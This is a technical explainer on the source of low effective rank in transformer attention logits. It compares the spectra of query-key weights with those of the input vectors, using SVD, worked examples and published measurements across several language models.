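# Whether low-rank structure in transformer attention comes from learned weights or from input data, and how to test it

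## Attention scores, the query-key matrix and effective rank

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that represent text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned weights. A head computes a score for every pair of tokens, which determines how much information from one token reaches the other.

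For a text of 1,000 tokens, an attention head computes a table of a million scores. In trained models, the sum of a few simple patterns often reproduces most of this table, which means the table is approximately low-rank. The scores depend on the weights, which stay fixed after training, and on the vectors of the input text. The low rank could come from either one, or from how the two interact. The answer affects how engineers can reduce the memory a model uses. It also matters to interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, because many of them try to work out what a head does by examining its weights without running any text.

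### One head, step by step

Take a text of $L$ tokens. Each token reaches the head as an input vector $x_i$ of $d_{model}$ numbers. The head has two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, each with $d_h$ rows and $d_{model}$ columns, and it uses them to turn every input vector into two shorter ones:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j.$$

The query of token $i$ is $q_i$, and the key of token $j$ is $k_j$. Both are vectors with $d_h$ entries, where $d_h$ is the head dimension. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used $d_{model} = 512$ and $d_h = 64$. Heads in current models mostly have 64 or 128 dimensions.

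The score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant:

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

These numbers are the attention logits, and $Z$ is the $L \times L$ matrix of them. The constant $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ is there to help training. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would make the softmax's gradients extremely small. The constant doesn't change the rank or effective rank of $Z$, because it scales every entry equally.

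The softmax then exponentiates each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. A row of scores 2, 1, 0 becomes 0.665, 0.245, 0.090. The head uses these results, called attention weights, to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no token draws on what comes after it.

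Adding the same constant to every logit in a row does not change the softmax output. The logits 12, 11, 10 give the same attention weights as 2, 1, 0 because the extra factor $e^{10}$ cancels in the division. Analysts therefore usually subtract each row's mean, which gives the row-centred logits (here 1, 0, −1). This is the same as subtracting the average key from every key before taking dot products, so a large average key can create a strong pattern in the raw logits that has no effect on attention.

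### One fixed matrix, changing inputs

Put the definitions of query and key into the formula for the score, and the two weight matrices end up side by side:

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^T M x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad M = W_Q^T W_K.$$

This $M$ is the query-key matrix. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the input vectors of a text, the full table is

$$Z = \frac{X M X^T}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

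Everything that training fixed in the scores sits in $M$, and everything that varies from text to text sits in $X$. (Some models add constant bias terms to queries and keys. An extra input coordinate that always equals 1 absorbs them.)

No practical implementation computes $M$, which at the 2017 sizes has 262,144 entries, compared with 65,536 in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together. McCormick points out in *Reframing Attention*, an informal account of the merged matrix, that the projections are kept separate for computational efficiency. $M$ is better for analysis because many different pairs of weight matrices produce the same $M$. For example, doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ leaves $M$, and therefore every score, unchanged.

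The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is already a sum of $d_h$ such products, one for each row of the weight matrices, so the rank of $M$ is at most $d_h$. The same argument applied to queries and keys shows that the rank of $Z$ is at most $d_h$, however long the text. Centring the rows cannot raise it, since centring only replaces each key with another vector of $d_h$ numbers. (Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, gives $d_h + 1$ as the bound for centred logits, which is correct but one too generous.)

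The limit restricts what a head can do. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved that if $d_h$ is at least the length of the text, and the input vectors are linearly independent, some choice of weights produces any table of positive attention weights. If $d_h$ is smaller, there are tables that no weights can produce. Their counterexample has two tokens and one dimension, with inputs 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the weights, so both its logits are zero and its attention is always split equally between the two tokens. They also reported a small loss in reading comprehension when BERT-large, a 2018 language model with a fixed total width of 1,024, has that width divided among more heads. Its F1 score was 90.89 with 8 heads and 90.45 with 32. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* shows a larger gap in theory,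 using a task based on nearest-neighbour search. One full-rank head can represent the task, but low-rank heads cannot approximate it unless their number grows exponentially with the embedding dimension.

Part of the low rank is guaranteed by construction and needs no experiment. If a head has $d_h = 64$, its score table for 1,000 tokens has rank at most 64, whatever the text or weights. The open question is how much the scores concentrate in fewer than 64 dimensions, and measuring this requires a finer measure than rank.

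### Singular values

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into column-times-row products in a particularly useful way:

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

The vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v$'s. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the strength of each piece. A small example:

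$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 1.5\\ 4.5 & 4.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & -1.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

In the first piece, every row is a multiple of (1, 1) and every column is a multiple of (1, 3). Its singular value is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$, and the second piece's is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, here 45 + 5 = 50, so the first piece accounts for 90% of that sum. Keeping the $r$ pieces with the largest singular values gives the rank-$r$ matrix with the smallest squared error.

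Suppose this small matrix were the query-key matrix of a head whose inputs have two numbers each. The first piece would then give a high score when the query token's vector points along (1, 3) and the key token's vector points along (1, 1). Such a pair, one vector for the query and one for the key, is a singular direction of $M$. The singular vectors of $Z$ instead have one entry per token, so each piece of its SVD is a pattern over the positions of one text, with large weights on some tokens as queries and on others as keys.

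The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values. The weight spectrum is the spectrum of $M$, and computing it requires no text. The logit spectrum is the spectrum of $Z$, usually row-centred, on a given text. Scaling either matrix by a constant such as $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ does not change the relative sizes of its singular values.

### Three ways to count

In practice, singular values rarely drop to exactly zero before the maximum possible rank, so researchers summarise them with an effective rank, which has several definitions. For example, the singular values 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 have squares 25, 9, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 40.

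The effective rank at 90% is the number of components needed to reach 90% of the summed squares. Two components reach 34 out of 40, or 85%, and three reach 95%, so the effective rank is 3. A second measure divides the sum of the singular values by the largest, giving 12/5 = 2.4. The participation ratio divides the square of the summed squares by the sum of the fourth powers, giving $40^2/724 \approx 2.2$. For $n$ equal singular values, the last two measures equal $n$, and so does the 90% count if $n$ is below 10. The three can differ widely on a spectrum with one dominant value and a long tail.

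| Singular values | Components for 90% of squares | Sum over largest | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10, then fifty 1s | 36 | 6 | 2.2 |

The matrix in the last row could be described as having an effective rank of 2 or 36, depending on the measure. Comparing a weight spectrum with a logit spectrum is meaningful only if both use the same measure, and a gap that is large under one measure may be modest under another.

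Papers measure effective rank differently. Lee uses the 90% count on squared singular values. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 99%, which would require all five components for the first list in the table. Others add up singular values without squaring them, in which case the same list needs four components to pass 90%. The survey *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) also uses the stable rank, the sum of the squares divided by the largest square, which is 1.6 for this list. None of these measures accounts for the softmax. A component with a small share of the squares can still determine which of two nearly tied tokens gets the larger attention weight.

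### What current models add

Three common features of language models complicate the formula $Z = XMX^T/\sqrt{d_h}$.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), a proposal of Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, makes the scores depend on word order. It cuts each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard settings, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, describe them, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of that. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens, so the score becomes

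$$Z_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_Q^T R^{\,j-i} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $R$ is the rotation for one step. A head with RoPE thus has a separate query-key matrix for every distance, and $M$ is the one for distance zero. The ceiling on the rank of $Z$ survives, because a rotated key still has $d_h$ numbers.

In most current models, layer normalisation rescales each token's vector just before it enters the head. It subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned factor and a learned shift to each component. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced a variant that skips the subtraction and the shift. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of both versions lies on an ellipsoid, so the head's input vectors cannot have arbitrary lengths. An analyst can treat the learned factors as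 part of the input by leaving them in $X$, or as part of the weights by multiplying them into $M$, and this choice changes the weight spectrum.

Grouped-query attention (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023, *GQA*) saves memory by giving each group of query heads in a layer one shared key head and one shared value head. Each query head keeps its own $W_Q$, and so its own $M$, but all the query-key matrices in a group share the same $W_K$, so their key-side singular directions lie in one common $d_h$-dimensional space. A count of heads therefore overstates the number of independent measurements in models that use this design, which Serret and colleagues call "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models.

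### Where the question came from

The claim that attention is low-rank became prominent with *Linformer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to reduce the computation attention needs for long texts. Wang and colleagues ran two sizes of the language model RoBERTa on 512-token sequences from Wikipedia and film reviews, and computed the singular values of the attention matrices, averaged over 10,000 sentences. The largest few singular values made up most of the total, more so in the higher layers. They concluded that "self-attention is low rank" and used this finding to build a model that performed about as well as the original.

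But their tables reported attention weights after the softmax, which changes the spectrum. Serret and colleagues compared the stages in Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, using the abstract of a research paper as input. The $d_h$ singular values of the logits declined moderately. The decline was steep for the exponentiated scores and less steep for the normalised attention weights. They tested only one short text, but that is enough to show that a result about one stage does not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues also stated a theorem that covers any inputs and any weight matrices, so it can't help decide whether trained weights or natural text produced what they measured in RoBERTa.

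In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed reading attention heads directly from their weights. They named the path from tokens to attention scores the query-key circuit and worked it out for small attention-only models. In the first layer, each input vector comes from a fixed dictionary of about 50,000 tokens, so multiplying $M$ by that dictionary on both sides gives a score for every pair of tokens. These scores show which earlier tokens a given token favours. McCormick tried something similar on a first-layer head of BERT and found that the weights matched "happy" most strongly with "make", "making", "made" and "makes". He did not check whether the head attends that way in actual sentences.

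Elhage and colleagues acknowledged the difficulties. Scores for different query tokens are not comparable, at least partly because the softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row. Beyond the first layer, $M$ acts on the residual stream, the running sum of a token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added to it. Those vectors depend on the text, so there is no fixed list of them.

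Lee offers two explanations for the low rank. Either the weights impose it, in which case one fixed projection would compress a head's keys for any text, or the text supplies it while the weights spread their strength evenly. This leaves out a third case, in which neither the weights nor the inputs are especially concentrated but they overlap in only a few directions. Two separate replacements would distinguish these cases for a head whose logits have an effective rank well below $d_h$ on some text. If the effective rank stays low when $M$ is kept and $X$ is replaced with inputs that lack the structure of language, the weights are enough to produce it. If it stays low when $X$ is kept and $M$ is replaced with a matrix of flat spectrum, the inputs are enough. If each replacement alone removes the low rank, the cause is the match between the weights and the inputs.

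This matters to anyone interpreting a head from its weights alone. If a few singular directions dominate $M$, and ordinary inputs have a normal share of those directions, then studying them should explain most of the head's scores on most texts. If instead the weight spectrum is nearly flat, as Lee reports for five models, the head has dozens of directions of similar strength, and the weights give no reason to study one before another. Some of those directions may never affect the scores. In the two-by-two example above, if all of a text's key-side vectors pointed along (−1, 1), the stronger piece would contribute nothing and the scores would come entirely from the weaker one. The weights would still determine every score, but a reader who chose the direction with the larger singular value would have studied the wrong one.

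## How inputs reshape the spectrum of a fixed matrix

The same head can have very different logit spectra on two texts, because the inputs multiply $M$ on both sides. For this purpose, one matrix holds everything that matters about the inputs of a text. It is the input second-moment matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{L}\sum_i x_i x_i^T = \frac{X^T X}{L}.$$

If $v$ is a unit vector, then $v^T C v$ is the average squared component of the inputs along $v$. Unlike a covariance matrix, $C$ is computed without first subtracting the mean input.

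### The second-moment formula

The nonzero singular values of $XMX^T$ are $L$ times those of $C^{1/2} M C^{1/2}$, where $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is $C$. If $C$ is diagonal, taking the square root of each entry gives $C^{1/2}$.

The proof is short. Every $X$ factors as $\sqrt{L}\,U C^{1/2}$, where $U$ has one row per token and preserves lengths in all the directions that the inputs occupy. Substituting this on both sides gives

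$$X M X^T = L\; U \left(C^{1/2} M C^{1/2}\right) U^T.$$

$U$ turns directions in input space into patterns over tokens without stretching them, so the singular values change only by the factor $L$.

The matrix in brackets has the same size for every text. Once a text is long enough for $C$ to settle, further tokens scale up all the singular values together, so the effective rank should stop growing. Li and Yao (2026) report GPT-2 measurements consistent with this in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*. On Wikipedia text, the stable rank and an entropy-based effective rank of the scores stayed moderate as sequences got longer, instead of growing in proportion to length.

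*A3* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to shrink trained models. If $\tilde{M}$ replaces $M$, the summed squared error in the scores is $L^2$ times the summed squared entries of $C^{1/2}(M - \tilde{M})C^{1/2}$. The best replacement of rank $r$ is therefore found by keeping the $r$ largest components of $C^{1/2} M C^{1/2}$, rather than of $M$, and then undoing the two multiplications by $C^{1/2}$. *CARE* (2026) uses a one-sided version, the singular values of $C^{1/2}$ times the key weights, to decide how much rank to keep in each layer.

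*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) derives a similar expression for fine-tuning, where the matrix is an update to a head's query weights. In one example, the update has two singular directions. The one with the larger singular value is perpendicular to every query input in the task, so it never changes a score. Keeping only the direction with the larger singular value would therefore discard the one responsible for all of the update's effect on the scores.

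The formula is exact for the full score table of one text, including the scores for later tokens that a causal mask discards. It is approximate when $C$ pools several texts, as with a calibration set, because the pooled table includes pairs that no head scores, with the query from one text and the key from another. With RoPE, $M$ changes with the distance between tokens, so no single $C^{1/2} M C^{1/2}$ describes the whole table. The same algebra still works on the rotated queries and keys. If $C_Q$ and $C_K$ are their second-moment matrices, the singular values of the unscaled scores are $L$ times those of $C_Q^{1/2} C_K^{1/2}$.

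### Examples in four dimensions

If the inputs are equally large in all directions, $C$ is a multiple of the identity and the logits inherit the spectrum of $M$. Otherwise the result depends on $M$, on $C$ and on how their directions line up. Take a head with four input dimensions and $d_h = 4$:

| Case | $M$ | $C$ | $C^{1/2} M C^{1/2}$ | Effective rank at 90%, weights | Effective rank at 90%, logits |
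|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | identity | diag(9, 1, 1, 1) | diag(9, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (b) | diag(9, 1, 1, 1) | identity | diag(9, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (c) | diag(9, 1, 1, 1) | diag(1/9, 1, 1, 1) | identity | 1 | 4 |

In case (a), the four singular values of $M$ are equal. Three components hold only 75% of the summed squares, so $M$ needs all four. The inputs are three times as large along the first coordinate as along the others, and the squared singular values of the logits are in the ratio 81:1:1:1, so one component holds 81/84 of the total, or about 96%.

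Case (b) has the same logit spectrum, but the weights cause the concentration. In case (c) the weight spectrum is just as steep, but the logit spectrum is flat because the inputs are only a third as large along the one direction that $M$ amplifies. The steepness of the weight spectrum alone therefore does not determine whether the logits are low-rank.

All three cases pair each query coordinate with the same key coordinate, but real heads need not do this. Suppose $C$ is still diag(9, 1, 1, 1), but $M$ pairs the first query coordinate with the second key coordinate, the second with the third, the third with the fourth and the fourth with the first. $M$ still has four equal singular values, but the singular values of the logits are now in the ratio 3:3:1:1, and the top component accounts for 45% of the sum of squares instead of 96%. So the spectra of $M$ and $C$ alone do not determine the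 spectrum of the logits.

Writing $M$ as a sum of its singular pieces $\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$ shows what else matters. If the inputs' coordinates along different singular directions are uncorrelated, piece $i$ contributes a singular value proportional to

$$\sigma_i \sqrt{(u_i^T C u_i)(v_i^T C v_i)}.$$

This expression combines the strength of the weights with the size of the inputs along the query-side and key-side directions. *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks a head's directions by almost the same expression, but with variances across tokens instead of second moments.

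Alignment can also produce low-rank logits when neither $M$ nor $C$ would do so alone. Suppose a head with $d_h = 2$ has $M$ = diag(1, 1, 0, 0), and the inputs have $C$ = diag(1, 0, 0, 1). The weights and inputs each use two directions equally, but they share only the first coordinate, so the logits have rank 1. If the inputs were spread evenly over all four coordinates, the same head would produce two equal components, the maximum for $d_h = 2$. The original inputs would also produce two equal components if $M$ were diag(1, 0, 0, 1), which is just as flat. In a model with 4,096-dimensional inputs and $d_h = 128$, a head responds to at most 128 query-side directions, so the inputs can vary along many directions that the head ignores.

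Some evidence suggests that weights and inputs line up in trained models. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular vectors of individual weight matrices with the principal axes of the inputs. In the language model Pythia, they found no overlap before training and a clear overlap after 1,000 updates, which then grew for the query and key matrices. Their measure takes the best match among all the axes, regardless of how large the inputs are along it. Case (c) would get a perfect score, so the result doesn't show whether the directions the weights amplify most are those where the inputs are large or small.

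### Why the logits look lower-rank than the inputs

In case (a) the inputs are not very concentrated. Their amplitudes are in the ratio 3:1:1:1 and their squares in the ratio 9:1:1:1, so the top direction holds 75% of the squared total and reaching 90% takes three components. One component is enough for the logits, because the inputs enter the score twice, as query and as key, which turns an amplitude ratio of 3:1 into 9:1. The effective rank at 90% uses squared singular values, so the ratio becomes 81:1.

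A gradual decline in input amplitude across many directions has a similar effect. Suppose $M$ is the identity in 64 dimensions, and the input amplitudes fall by 5% from each direction to the next. The effective rank at 90% is 58 for the weights, 23 for the inputs and 12 for the logits. The logit spectrum can therefore be much steeper than the input spectrum even when the weights have no low-rank structure.

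The inputs enter each attention score twice, while the weights enter only once. If one direction has three times the singular value of another in $M$, it contributes 9 times as much to the sum of squared singular values of the score matrix. If it instead has three times the input amplitude on both sides, it contributes 81 times as much. Modest unevenness in the inputs can therefore outweigh considerably greater unevenness in the weights.

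### A mean vector shared by all tokens

The inputs of a text often have a large part in common. Let $\mu$ be the mean input and $\tilde{X}$ the matrix of deviations from it, so that $X = \mathbf{1}\mu^T + \tilde{X}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying out gives

$$X M X^T = (\mu^T M \mu)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T + (\tilde{X} M \mu)\,\mathbf{1}^T + \mathbf{1}\,(\tilde{X} M^T \mu)^T + \tilde{X} M \tilde{X}^T.$$

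The constant $\mu^T M \mu$ is added to every logit. If $\mu$ is large and $M$ does not make this product small, the constant dominates and the raw logits are nearly rank-one. It does not affect the softmax, and neither does $\tilde{X} M \mu$, which only adds a constant to each row. But $\tilde{X} M^T \mu$ adds a key-specific amount to the logits, the same for every query. This term also has rank one, and row-centring does not remove it.

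The same $C$ can therefore produce quite different attention. In case (a), suppose the first coordinate is 3 for every token. It adds 9 to every score and has no effect on the attention weights, which depend entirely on the other three coordinates. If instead it is +3 for half the tokens and −3 for the other half, it adds +9 or −9 to each score and largely determines where the head attends. The raw singular values are the same either way. Li and Yao give a more extreme example with two tables. One has a single large entry in a corner and zeros elsewhere. The other has the same small entry in every cell, chosen so that the squared entries of both tables have the same sum. The two tables have the same singular values, but only the second gives uniform attention.

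Sanyal and colleagues give a direction a score of zero if all keys have the same component along it, because it then adds only a constant to each row. Their formula also gives zero if all queries have the same component but the keys differ. This seems to be a mistake, since such a direction gives each key a bonus shared by all queries, which can change attention substantially. They also point out that with RoPE, a component common to all tokens adds a bias that depends on distance, whereas without RoPE it would add a constant.

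Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the shared mean in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*. Late in training, the mean of the vectors entering a deep feed-forward block had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their top singular direction. The mean generally grew relative to the rest of the activations during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The 0.99 figure is for feed-forward inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about the inputs to attention heads.

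*Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) describes an experiment that added an increasingly large bias to a layer's inputs, which moved the attention scores away from zero, as the formula predicts. A follow-up, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), reports that queries and keys drift along a shared direction during training, which makes their dot products larger in absolute value. *Q-Filters* (Godey, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama models, a head's queries have a clearly nonzero mean along only one direction. A key's position along that direction predicts its average score, which measures the shared bonus in practice. In some heads, the queries or keys are almost rank-one.

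### Three meanings of "from the data"

Lee concludes from the flat weight spectra that "the compression lives in the data, not the weights." If the spectrum of $M$ is flat, then by the formula the compression would come from $C$ and its alignment with $M$. But $C$ describes vectors that the model has already processed, and Lee credits layer normalisation and the preceding transformer blocks with shaping them. "Data" could mean the input text, the hidden states that earlier layers produce for any text, or the training data that shaped the weights.

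If the text is the cause, $C$ should change substantially from one text to another, and so should the directions that matter. Lee's advice to compress keys with projections that change with every context depends on the text being the cause, which a flat $M$ doesn't establish. If every text gave case (a) with the same $C$, one fixed projection onto the first coordinate would keep 96% of the squares for all of them, although nobody could have found that projection from $M$ alone.

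Earlier layers can impose such a common structure on any text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied the first token, whose vector in the residual stream becomes thousands of times larger than usual in many models. In each model, the jump happens at a fixed layer regardless of the input, for example layer 5 in Pythia 410M. They proved that one sufficiently large vector makes the whole matrix of hidden states nearly rank-one. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to that token in Llama 3 8B, the hidden states stayed spread over more directions, and heads in later layers stopped concentrating their attention on the first token. So a trained component of an earlier layer caused this concentration, not the wording of the text.

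It does not carry over to $C$ directly, because layer normalisation rescales the first token's vector to an ordinary length before it enters a head. The vector keeps its direction, however, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that this token's representation becomes highly consistent across inputs before it reaches attention, so its queries and keys are nearly the same each time. The shared direction that Godey and colleagues identified also barely changed when they computed it from different datasets. Such structure is "input-driven" for a single head, but in the model as a whole it comes mostly from weights.

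Training data also affect $M$. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient step on the query-key matrix adds a weighted sum of products $x_i x_j^T$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the head's inputs on the training text. The directions in $M$ therefore come partly from the directions of those inputs.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from time series. In *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared Chronos, a forecasting model whose input vectors occupy few directions, with T5, a language model of the same architecture. In wider versions of T5, the number of sizeable singular values in the query weights grew almost in proportion to the width, while in Chronos it stayed low. They then trained versions of Chronos with fixed input vectors, and when they raised the rank of those vectors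 from 1 to 32, the ranks of the attention weights rose too. They also proved that low-rank inputs need only low-rank weights. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find such weights, so the experiment adds evidence about what training does.

Training data can also make $M$ compensate for $C$ instead of resembling it. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, analysed a head that learns to attend when the query token contains one feature and the key token contains another. A feature here is a direction that represents some property. After training, $M$ has rank one, and its singular directions are the two features multiplied by the inverse of the sum of $x x^T$ over all features. This sum plays much the same role as $C$, so the weights shrink along directions that many features share. Case (c), where $M = C^{-1}$, is an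 extreme version of this compensation. A flat or steep spectrum in $M$ may therefore be a response to the head's training inputs, and measuring $M$ without any text does not remove their influence.

### Why there is no percentage split

In general, a head's low rank has no defined percentage split between inputs and weights, because the result depends on which is counted first. If $M$ and $C$ are both diag(3, 1, 1, 1), the top component of the logits holds 96% of the squares, compared with 25% if both were flat. Making $M$ steep first raises the share from 25% to 75%, and making $C$ steep then raises it to 96%. This attributes 50 percentage points to the weights and 21 to the inputs. Reversing the order swaps these numbers. Averaging over the two orders would produce a split, but it would be a convention. In case (c), steep weights alone would give 96% and the inputs bring it back down to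 25%, so the inputs' contribution would be negative.

The split also depends on the coordinates. In case (a), dividing the first coordinate of every input by 3 and multiplying the first row and the first column of $M$ by 3 leaves every score unchanged. But $C$ is now the identity and $M$ is diag(9, 1, 1, 1), which is case (b), so the cause appears to have moved from the inputs to the weights. Rotating the coordinates would not do this, but stretching them does, so it matters whether the learned scale factors of layer normalisation count as part of $X$ or of $M$. Even with that choice fixed, an analyst can measure only how the effective rank changes when other inputs replace $X$ or another matrix replaces $M$, and the result depends on the replacement chosen.

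## Measurements of both spectra in trained models

Before anyone compared the two for attention scores, engineers knew that a transformer's weights are often harder to compress than the vectors passing through them. In *DRONE* (2021), Chen, Yu and colleagues tried to speed up BERT by replacing its weight matrices with low-rank ones. Dropping the smaller singular values would have caused large errors, because the larger half made up only about 60% of the total, compared with 50% if all were equal. So they looked for low-rank matrices that work well on the inputs each layer actually receives. They give the example of a full-rank five-by-five matrix, which no rank-two matrix can replace for every input. If the inputs all lie in a two-dimensional subspace, though, a rank-two matrix gives exactly the same outputs.

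*Compressing Transformers* (Yu and Wu, 2023) compares the weights and outputs of the layers that produce queries, keys and values in DeiT-B, an image classifier. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the outputs reached 90% of their energy in fewer dimensions than the weights did. The measurements cover these layers, not the attention scores of individual heads.

### Lee's comparison of weights and logits

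Lee measured the weight spectrum and the logit spectrum of every head in five open language models ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

Because $M$ can have thousands of rows and columns, Lee used QR factorisation to compute the weight spectrum from a smaller matrix. Lee factored $W_Q^T$ into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns times a $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $R_Q$, and factored the key weights the same way. Matrices with perpendicular unit columns preserve lengths, so the nonzero singular values of $M$ are those of $R_Q R_K^T$, which is only 64 by 64 or 128 by 128.

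To measure the logit spectrum, Lee took 256 tokens from each of five Project Gutenberg texts: works by Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare and Adam Smith, and the King James Bible. For each text, each head's queries and keys give a 256 by 256 matrix of logits, computed after the position rotation in models that use RoPE. The matrix includes the scores for later tokens, which the causal mask would discard. Lee subtracted each row's mean and computed the singular values. The results are medians over all heads and texts.

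| Model | $d_h$ | Query heads | Effective rank at 90%, weights | Effective rank at 90%, logits | Weights if all singular values were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 144 | 49 | 2 | 58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 512 | 38 | 8 | 58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 672 | 75 | 11 | 116 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 576 | 70 | 11 | 116 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 1,024 | 66 | 10 | 116 |

The strongest component of the logits accounts for 72% of the summed squares in GPT-2 and 41% to 46% in the other four models. The strongest component of the weights accounts for only 4% to 6%.

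Lee's abstract gives the number of key-value heads as 5,888, but the query heads in the table add up to 2,928. The larger number probably comes from a companion paper of the same date, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026), which reports 5,888 key-value heads across 16 models. That paper lists 352 key-value heads for the two LLaMA models, which have 1,184 query heads between them, so several query heads share each key matrix. The mistake does not affect the medians, but the study contains far fewer independent measurements than the abstract suggests.

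The size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. The weights need about 5 to 25 times as many components as the logits to reach 90%, but only 2.3 to 3.4 times as many to reach 99%. GPT-2's logits reach 90% with two components but need 18 to reach 99%, because they have a few strong components and many weak ones. Other measures can differ even more. Li and Yao measured GPT-2's attention weights after the softmax on texts of 1,024 tokens and found a median stable rank of 1.18 but a median entropy-based effective rank of 314.

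Low rank is also different from sparsity, where a few large entries would account for most of the table. In the companion paper, Lee averaged results over GPT-2, Pythia-410M and LLaMA-3.2-1B. The top 20 singular components held 98% of the squares, while the 20 largest entries in each row held 54%. (For the causal part of the table alone, 20 components held 92%.)

A plot of one LLaMA-3.2-1B head's scores on text by Dickens shows two patterns that give an idea of what the components contain. Scores for the first token average about 6.1 above the row mean, and each token's score for itself averages about 1.5 above it. The first pattern forms a bright column and takes just one component, because every query gives the same key a bonus. The second forms a bright diagonal, which takes many components, because a matrix with equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a completely flat spectrum.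 A head that only gave every token a high score for itself would therefore look high-rank, even though its behaviour is simple to describe.

### Lee's conjecture

Lee concludes that the compression comes from the data. This leads to a broader conjecture that logits have low effective rank whenever a trained transformer processes natural language, because the vectors that reach its heads vary in only a few dimensions. Lee suggests that a head's spare dimensions let it work in many different contexts.

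The effective rank of the logits varies by at most about one component across the five texts, which is one of two findings meant to show that the pattern is general. This is good evidence that the number of components is stable for English prose, drama and scripture. It does not show whether the texts use the same components, and Lee's case against fixed projections depends on whether they do.

The second is that doubling the head dimension roughly doubles the effective rank of the weights, while that of the logits stays at 10 or 11. However, the 10 and 11 both come from models with 128-dimensional heads. Within the LLaMA family, going from 64 to 128 dimensions raises the weights' effective rank from 38 to 75 and the logits' from 8 to 11. At the 99% threshold, the logits' effective rank rises from 23 to 39, so the weaker part of the logit spectrum does seem to grow with the head dimension.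 This comparison can't isolate the effect of head dimension, because the larger model differs in other ways too.

Lee left open whether the pattern extends beyond language. Yu and Wu's results on an image classifier suggest that a similar pattern does, although they measured the outputs of whole layers, not the logits of single heads. If the pattern does occur in image models, its explanation can't be specific to natural language.

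### How flat the weights are

Lee describes the weight spectrum as flat in every model. If it were exactly flat, each singular value would contribute the same share, so reaching 90% would take 58 of 64 components, or 116 of 128. GPT-2 comes closest, at 49 of 64. The three models with $d_h = 128$ need only 66 to 75, a little over half.

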